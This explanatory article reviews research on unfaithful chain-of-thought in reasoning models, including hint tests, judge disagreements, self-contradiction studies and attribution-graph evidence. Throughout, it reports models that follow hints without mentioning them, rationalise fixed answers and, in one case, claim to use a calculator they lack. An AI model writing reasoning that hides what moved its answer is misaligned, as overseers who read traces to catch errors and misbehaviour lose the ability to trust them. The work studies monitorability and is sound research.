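# Internal causes of unfaithful chain-of-thought in reasoning models

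## What is unfaithful chain-of-thought, and what would count as its internal cause?

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text that a language model writes as its reasoning before it gives an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model will typically write that it needs the third side, apply the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, add the three lengths and answer 30 cm. In the paper's second version of the example, the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from.

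A chain of thought is unfaithful when it leaves out or misstates what produced the answer. The problem matters most for reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. These traces can run to thousands of tokens, and people read them to find errors and catch misbehaviour. Explaining what happens inside the model when a trace is unfaithful is a separate task from determining whether it is, and requires some knowledge of how these models produce text.

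### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have written so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers can therefore store different information in different directions, and what one layer writes stays there until another removes it.

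Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to it at another. The second is a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the input and starts again.

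Nothing in a model's design forces its answer to pass through the written steps of its chain of thought. When the model writes its answer, attention can draw on those steps, but it can also draw directly on the question, any hint in the prompt, and results that earlier layers computed at those positions and that never became words. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two highways for information, the residual stream running up through the layers and the attention streams running across the text.

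### What reinforcement learning rewards

Nor does the usual training. Reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model by setting it problems with checkable answers and strengthening whatever text led to success. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote sixteen attempts at each question. A rule compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against tests, and an equally weighted reward checked that the reasoning stood between the right tags. Each attempt then received an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of the group:

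A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

If all sixteen attempts follow the format and four have the right answer, each of those four gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. A right answer gets the same +1.7 whether it followed from the written steps or the model recalled it from memory and then wrote steps to justify it. The method is very effective at producing right answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

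Later stages do assess the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor, one reward measured the share of the trace's words in the target language, and a safety model checked the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. But no reward compared the trace with the computation that produced the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) attributes after-the-fact reasoning to training that rewards a correct answer but not the answer's causal dependence on the trace. This argument from incentives shows only that the training permits a gap between the trace and the computation.

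### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definition of faithfulness predates reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

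They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility. People who could tell by reading an explanation whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue for assessing how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model's process.

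The definition leaves open how to check whether a chain of thought is faithful. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four requirements, which they list as jointly necessary. The steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on some ulterior factor. The text must be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal operation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound. Barez and colleagues concede that this last requirement fits awkwardly with the others, because a record of bad reasoning can still be accurate. Relevance, dependence and completeness are the requirements that matter for studying internal causes.

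No one can observe a model's "true reasoning process" and compare the text with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead measure faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

### The hint test

The most common proxy is the hint test. A tester asks a model the same question with and without a cue to one answer, sees whether the cue changes the answer, and then checks whether the trace mentions the cue. For example, suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Neptune. The correct answer is Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours, and the model answers C. The tester then adds a sentence in which an expert recommends D, and runs the model again.

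Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, label the possible outcomes:

- *Motivated*: the unhinted answer differs from the hint, and the hinted answer matches it. The model moves from Jupiter to Neptune.
- *Resistant*: the unhinted answer differs from the hint, and the model keeps it. It says Jupiter both times.
- *Aligned*: the model gives the hinted answer with or without the hint. Here the tester would have hinted at Jupiter.

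Responses that switch to an option other than the hinted one, such as Mars when the hint is Neptune, are uncommon and fall outside the labels. Motivated and aligned responses both end on the hinted option, so a reader needs the unhinted run to tell them apart.

Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at each answer option in turn, using three kinds of cue: an expert's opinion, an earlier reply placed in the conversation as if the model had already answered, and a tag in the prompt's markup that marks one option as correct. They also had the model always choose its most probable next token. When a model samples tokens at random, two runs can differ by chance, so the tester needs many runs of each prompt.

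Most studies count a motivated response as unfaithful if its trace never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer's computation runs in parallel across many parts, so a trace written one word after another has to leave some of it out. Using causal mediation analysis, which isolates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, they found that an unmentioned hint can act partly through the written reasoning. The written steps can therefore help produce the answer even when they omit the hint that led to them.

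This is a good reason not to treat every trace that omits the hint as a sham. But for a reader who wants to know why the answer changed, the hint was the one thing the trace needed to include. Mentioning the hint is not strong evidence of faithfulness either, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a trace can acknowledge the hint and still contain other steps that made no difference to the answer.

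### Four gaps that go by one name

Writers on the subject use "unfaithful" for several things that need not occur together.

An *unmentioned influence* is a factor that changed the answer and does not appear in the trace. This is what the hint test detects.

*Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning that a model writes after it has internally settled on an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls such an answer "pre-committed".

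*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning whose steps are biased towards a conclusion fixed in advance, such as a hinted answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, borrow the term from psychology, where it means emphasizing reasons for a desired outcome and downplaying reasons against it.

*Performative reasoning* occurs when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing reasoning steps without saying so. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between how early a classifier can predict the final answer from the model's activations and how early another model can predict it from the trace. The classifier can predict the answer well before the other model can.

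The planet question shows how one of these can occur without the others. Suppose there is no hint, and the model's internal state fixes the answer before it writes the first word. It writes, "Jupiter. It turns in about ten hours, and the other three take longer." This reasoning is only post-hoc, since the reasons are true, the answer comes first, and no influence is left out. If the model, in the same internal state, had worked through Earth, Mars and Neptune as though it had not yet settled on an answer, the trace would also be performative.

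With the hint for Neptune added, a trace might open with "The expert says Neptune, so what supports that?" and then gather only favourable facts. This reasoning is motivated, but the trace conceals nothing. Howe and Carroll stress that a chain of thought can be a perfectly faithful record of motivated reasoning and still mislead its reader. The answer isn't necessarily settled when the search for support begins, since the search may fail and the model may choose Jupiter.

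A harder case is the following trace, again with the hint in the prompt: "Neptune turns in 16 hours. Jupiter is far larger, so it must turn more slowly, perhaps in 20. Neptune." The trace doesn't mention the hint. The hint may only have led the model to consider Neptune first, after which the model made an ordinary mistake about Jupiter and drew the conclusion that followed. Or the hinted answer may have shaped the mistake, since Neptune comes out faster only if Jupiter's figure exceeds 16. The trace omits an influence in both cases, but it is motivated reasoning only in the second. Rereading the trace cannot show which happened, because the text is the same either way.

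Published papers often blur these distinctions. Mirtaheri and Belkin define motivated reasoning as rationalising a predetermined answer, which includes post-hoc reasoning, and they apply the label "motivated" to a pair of answers rather than to the steps between them. Yet the gaps these terms describe do seem to occur on different kinds of questions. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithfulness more often on questions where the model's prior belief was weak. It also found that answers that stayed the same with and without a chain of thought, a common sign of post-hoc reasoning, came mostly from questions where the belief was strong.

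Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trace unfaithfulness to two causes in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*. One is post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps rationalise a predetermined answer. The other is the *spurious reasoning chain*, whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces from four models. They attributed about 42% of the unfaithful traces to post-hoc reasoning and 58% to spurious chains. The most common of the more specific signs of unfaithfulness was a skipped step. Correctness was a poor guide to faithfulness, since 185 traces were unfaithful with a right answer and 189 were faithful with a wrong one.

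The experts worked by reading, a practice Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. Shen and colleagues accept that the internal process can't be seen and use visible signs instead. There is some evidence that these signs are related to the internal process. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compared written steps with a map of the model's internal computation. The post-hoc label correlated mainly with mismatches in content (0.58, against 0.22 for mismatches in how the steps connect), and the spurious label mainly with mismatches in connection (0.61, against 0.24 for content). These correlations are moderate and come from one method. Even a reliable label would classify a faulty text without explaining what in the network produced it.

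### Three levels of cause

Suppose the model answers Neptune and someone asks why. One explanation describes the computation that produced the answer. For example, attention might have carried the letter D from the expert's sentence to the position where the model gives its answer. A second explains why the model ran that computation instead of another, since the same model can compare rotation periods and might have resisted the hint on an easier question. A third describes the training that made the model likely to copy the hint and unlikely to acknowledge it. A researcher could know the computation in detail without knowing why the model ran it, or know that a kind of training widens the gap without knowing what it changed inside the model.

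A *feature* is a direction or unit in a model's activations that represents a recognisable concept or operation, such as "implausible" or "add a number near 60". Researchers can try to explain a model's computation in terms of these features.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues build theirs by subtracting the average activation that precedes "no" answers from the average that precedes "yes" answers. A new case scores high if its activation points in the same direction as this difference.

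*AUC*, the area under the curve, is a common score for a probe. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to test whether that direction causes a behaviour. Careful researchers repeat the test with a random vector of the same size, because a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt an answer.

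A causal claim at any level must make accurate predictions, hold up when researchers intervene on the proposed cause, and apply to cases that weren't used to develop the claim. How these requirements apply in practice depends on the level.

| Level | Prediction | Intervention | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation behind this answer | Activations indicate the answer, or the hint's part in it | Changing those activations changes the answer, and an equal random change does so less | Other questions |
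| Why that computation ran | Something measurable beforehand separates prompts where the model copies from prompts where it calculates | Altering that factor switches the route while the question stays the same | Other kinds of hint, other tasks |
| The training that made it likely | Rewards or data forecast which models develop the gap | Retraining with one element changed widens or narrows it | Other model families and sizes |

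Prediction alone is weak evidence of an internal cause. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. For example, Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes could recover the hinted option at the end of a trace even when the model had not followed the hint.

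Intervention gives better evidence, but it also leaves room for doubt. Cox and colleagues hold that a direction representing the pre-committed answer must both predict and cause the answer, and that even this is not enough. They added their steering vector at every position after the prompt, including where the model wrote its final answer. Part of the effect may therefore come from directly changing the probability of the answer token, without changing any earlier commitment.

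Tests on "new cases" vary in how much those cases differ from the training data. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested their probes on questions that they had kept out of training in every hinted version. Boppana and colleagues went further by applying probes trained on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. An attribution graph, which maps the features that led to one output token on one prompt, can explain that computation in detail, but whether the explanation holds for other prompts has to be tested separately.

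Testing whether training causes unfaithful reasoning requires another training run, and researchers mostly make do with small models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts that already contained the answer, to make its reasoning post-hoc. Success in such an experiment shows that this kind of training can produce unfaithful reasoning. Testing whether ordinary reinforcement learning does produce it requires comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

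## How often do reasoning models leave out what moved their answers?

The hint test is older than reasoning models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to think step by step about multiple-choice questions. They had reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that the models often picked whatever was in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the ordering. When the pattern pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

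Later tests have mostly used hints that give the answer outright, which are easier to put into words than a pattern in the position of answers.

### Six kinds of hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a visual pattern marking one option, metadata containing the answer, grading code that revealed the answer, and a notice that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. Some hints were right and others were deliberately wrong.

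According to Anthropic's account of the study, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 did so in 39%. In one example, Claude answers D, then switches to C when the prompt's metadata lists C, without mentioning the metadata in its trace. On the group of prompts that included the unauthorized-access notice, Claude's rate was higher, at 41%, and R1's was lower, at 19%, so which model mentioned the hint more often depended on the type of hint.

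The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also seemed to mention the hint less often on harder questions. When Chen and colleagues tried further reinforcement learning as a remedy, the rates of mention rose for a while and then levelled off.

Anthropic lists several limits, including contrived scenarios, multiple-choice questions, and models from only two developers. The tasks were also too easy to require a chain of thought, which is the limit that matters most for an internal explanation. A model can read "the answer is C" and write C without intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its chain of thought.

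### Newer models, and the trouble with judges

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from nine families and ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Text hints moved the answer in 10,276 cases. (Young's visual hint, which simply put the wrong option first, rarely worked, and he left it out of the comparison.)

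Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the rate. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The rate could also vary widely between hints for the same model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grading hint 96.4% of the time and the professor's opinion 24.2% of the time.

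Young also scored the traces a second way, by running a keyword search and then having three other models vote on the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
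| Metadata | A tag containing the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | Someone got the answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young suggests, based on the Sonnet column, that models admit to breaking rules more readily than to yielding to social pressure, perhaps because training encourages them to flag ethical problems. The keyword-search column does not support this, since the professor's opinion ranks highest there. The two columns are based on different standards. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the trace relied on the professor to reach its answer. A trace that says "the professor favours D, but I should check" and then argues for D on other grounds can pass the keyword search and fail with the judge.

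*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) quantifies this disagreement. On the professor hint, 883 traces passed the keyword-and-vote method but failed the Sonnet judge, while 2 did the reverse. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06 on that hint and no higher than 0.42 on any hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

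The published rates are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend. R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Both studies find that some hints are much more likely than others to go unmentioned, but they do not establish which ones. Young found no consistent relationship between a model's typical trace length and its rate. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding on length, because Young compared models with each other, while Chen and colleagues compared traces that mentioned the hint with traces that did not.

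In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (October 2026) tested eleven models, including the closed models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on graduate-level science questions with hints toward a wrong answer. Each model got 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint, so when it switched to the hinted answer, it was usually abandoning a correct answer it could reach. They calculated the percentage of all questions on which the model switched without acknowledging the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option with no hint. For a simple hint, an answer tag next to the question, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Developers of closed models often release only a summary of the reasoning trace, so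 some of GPT-5.5's omissions may have arisen in the summary.

How easily a model was swayed by hints was separate from how often it concealed their influence. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints more than any other model but had a middling rate of concealment, while GPT-5.5, which concealed the most, was only moderately easy to sway.

Dhoot and colleagues then replaced the answer tag with a rule that the model had to work out, such as a piece of modular arithmetic. Most models followed these hints without mentioning them at close to the baseline rate. Opus 4.8 still followed the hints often, but almost always mentioned them. The rate of unmentioned following didn't exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint family. A natural explanation is that the models couldn't do the arithmetic without writing it down. This can't fully explain the result, because the models usually wrote out the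 working even for hints they could decode without it. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a model is less inclined to use a hint once it has to reason about it explicitly.

Disclosure also depends on where a cue appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's own leanings. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a model working as an agent receives emails and documents. They counted a reasoning trace as disclosing the cue's influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model disclosed the influence less often when the text came from the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Every model also disclosed it less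 often when it had to infer the user's leanings from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated them.

The models could read the cues. All eleven that took a separate comprehension test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time. One weakness is that some answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence, since each issue had two sides and answers took the user's side in only 43% to 58% of cases in each condition. In those cases, there was no tailoring to include in the trace.

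### Contradictions without a planted hint

In all of these tests, the researchers inserted the influence themselves. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions on ordinary questions. They asked a model whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is bigger than X. The correct answer to one question has to be yes and to the other no.

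Their main example concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answers no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it writes that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense, and answers no again, this time incorrectly. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each trace looks passable alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated geography favoured "no".

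To count such cases, Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs of questions, filtered out ambiguous ones and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole family of similar questions, such as comparisons of book length, had to lean at least 5 points towards yes or no. And the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. The last two conditions screen out pairs where the model simply handles one phrasing better.

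GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly with a budget of 64,000 tokens, because it wrote at length and invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

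Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on two of 4,834 pairs, yet it left out three-quarters of the hints it used. These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had already changed, while most questions about rivers and books contain nothing that would influence an answer so strongly. The low contradiction rate shows that this bias seldom decides a reasoning model's answer, but it provides little evidence about whether the trace would disclose the bias when it did.

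The cause of the contradictions is also less certain than in a hint test. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and that a different answer may then follow from faithful reasoning. As evidence against this explanation, they cite models that state the same facts each time they answer one version of a question but change them for the other, for example by giving the same film a different release date. When they collected far more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, about three-quarters of those pairs still met the criteria, so most of them were not due to chance in sampling.

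Yes-or-no comparisons cover only a small part of what can influence an answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for odd responses to real user prompts, then edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma was answering without a reasoning trace, but the agent also found unfaithful chains of thought in reasoning models. A test for a known cue would have missed the misleading variable names, because nobody would have thought to plant them as a hint.

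### Is a trace unfaithful if it never names the hint?

Most of the percentages from hint tests are based on the assumption that a chain of thought is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava, who call such chains of thought incomplete, tested this assumption, mainly on three small models. They first confirmed the usual result: at least 80% of the answers that a hint had changed came with a chain of thought that didn't mention it. They then ran other faithfulness tests on the same chains of thought.

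In one test, researchers replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces passed this test in many settings, and 60% passed in the setting with the highest share. In another test, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn one written step, then checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

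Their mediation analysis separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then, averaged over questions:

direct effect = *p*(hint, original trace) − *p*(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, hinted trace) − *p*(no hint, original trace)

In the planet example, the tester would take the trace the model wrote when an expert recommended Neptune, delete the expert from the prompt, and check whether the trace alone still makes the model more likely to answer Neptune. If it does, part of the hint's influence passes through the written steps. This indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every dataset when the hint was an expert's opinion. When the hint was metadata that stated the answer, the direct effect, which bypasses the written steps, was generally larger, as one would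 expect if the model copies the answer and writes reasoning to fit it.

None of this shows that the trace is an accurate account of what happened. The earlier trace ends in Neptune because it wrongly gives Jupiter a 20-hour day. If the hint produced that figure, it influenced the answer through the false step, and the trace would pass the mediation test because of the same step that misleads the reader. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes hints as working this way, by nudging many small choices along the trace.

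The evidence on reasoning models is limited and mixed. Zaman and Srivastava tested one, Qwen-3-32B, on two datasets. When the hint came from an expert, the model's traces carried some of its influence on one dataset. When the hint was in metadata, the indirect effect was negative on both datasets, so the hinted traces made the hinted answer less likely. A model that follows a hint even though its written reasoning favors other answers is a good candidate for unfaithfulness in the full sense.

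They also sampled each hinted question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. For the expert's opinion, the small Gemma model reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16, and they take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But repeated sampling produces a steep rise even when mentions are rare. A model that mentions the hint in just 13% of independent samples has a 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, chance of doing so at least once in sixteen, while someone who reads a single trace still has a 13% chance of learning about the hint. The curves for metadata and for visual marks, which stayed almost flat in the small models, are more informative because they show that some hints are hardly ever mentioned in any sample, rather than being left out of some traces by chance.

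Their automated judge was weak at spotting mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The results from the ellipsis and unlearning tests still held when they kept only traces with no hint-related words.

Barez and colleagues respond briefly to this work in the November 2026 version of their paper. They grant that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also accept that an incomplete trace can be informative when its steps causally affect the answer, which concedes much of the point. Their main criticism is of papers that treat the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025 base a central claim on that assumption. Well-documented failures are enough to support this criticism, but they don't establish how common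 such failures are. Barez and colleagues still recommend reading traces to monitor models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, is also concerned with monitoring. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), a reply to the findings from Anthropic and others, examines whether a trace contains enough information to show that a model used a clue, even when the model doesn't admit it. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer had to come from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles buried in emails.

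METR scored the traces by two standards. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue, which the models did not do reliably even when the clue was complicated. The relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step of decoding the clue, even if it didn't say where the clue came from. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. A separate model that saw the problem and the response, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the others as not using it. It did nearly as well when the clue was trivial.

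This is strong evidence that a trace can reveal a model's use of a clue without acknowledging it. However, two features of the design made detection easier. The models mostly ignored the clues until METR added what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them comply, and that prompt may have also encouraged them to discuss the clues. The problems were also beyond the models' abilities, so a right answer with no real derivation stood out. On a multiple-choice question that a model could plausibly answer either way, it can argue fluently for the hinted option without leaving an obvious gap in its reasoning.

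### What an internal account has to explain

- **Silence is common, but it isn't fixed.** The same model given the same hint will mention it in one sample and omit it in the next, at least for some hints.
- **The cue matters, and so does its location.** Models write about some hints far more than others, and identical text draws less acknowledgment from a tool than from a user.
- **Models differ in ways that size doesn't predict.** The ones that follow hints most are not the ones that conceal them most.
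- **Difficulty pulls in two directions.** Harder questions seem to come with fewer mentions of the hint, whereas a hint that is itself hard to decode usually leaves its working on the page.
- **Neither a planted hint nor a short trace is required.** Models rationalise answers to ordinary questions too, and in Chen and colleagues' tests the traces that hid the hint were the longer ones.

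## What did attribution graphs show about a model working backwards from a hint?

In the planet example, a reader couldn't tell from the text whether a 20-hour day for Jupiter was an ordinary mistake or a figure chosen to make Neptune win. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, but they could look inside the model to find out which had happened. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, needed the cosine of a large number but couldn't calculate it directly, and the user had already suggested a final answer. The researchers traced Haiku's value for the cosine back to the user's suggestion.

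### From neurons to a graph

A model's own units are hard to read. A single neuron in a multilayer perceptron usually responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the perceptrons using features that people can interpret. At each layer ℓ it computes:

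a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists how active each feature at that layer is, and ŷ(ℓ) estimates what the layer's perceptron adds to the stream. The W terms are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Without this, the same concept tends to reappear as a separate feature in successive layers.

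Training reduces both the error in ŷ and the amount of feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at any one token. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text passages that activate it.

Replacing the perceptrons with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*, which roughly copies the original. On an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on about 50% of test prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had removed the prompts on which the original was very confident or wrong. To study a single prompt, they therefore correct the copy by adding an error term wherever the transcoder's estimate is off and reusing the original model's attention patterns on that prompt. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, but only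 because the error terms make up the difference, so it may still reach that output in a different way.

Holding the attention patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors that normalise the stream, makes the influence of one feature on another a matter of multiplication and addition:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The influence of a source feature on a target feature is the source's activation times the total weight of the direct paths between them. If a feature for "4" has an activation of 3 and its direct paths to a later feature have a total weight of 0.2, it contributes 0.6 to the later feature's input. That input is the sum of all such contributions, including those from error terms.

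The graph traces these contributions from one output token back to the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the features and links that most affect the output. With the default settings, it removes about 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of features can remain, and researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

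The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing a group of features in that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

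The same graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skip Texas. If Haiku had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", it would have described a real part of its computation but left out the direct route. Graphs in this work usually have several parallel routes, which supports Zaman and Srivastava's point that a written trace has to leave out some of the computation.

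### A square root, a guess and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought. In one, Haiku has to compute the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph shows that it finds the square root of 64, which is 8, and so arrives at 0.8. The chain of thought is faithful on this step because it reports the calculation the model performed.

In another case, Haiku has to compute cos(23423) without a suggested answer. It writes that it is using a calculator, which it doesn't have, and gives a number. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without regard for whether it is true. They concede that the model may be doing something their method misses, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines, which cluster near 1 and −1. This kind of unfaithfulness doesn't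 fit neatly under post-hoc or motivated reasoning, because no conclusion was fixed in advance.

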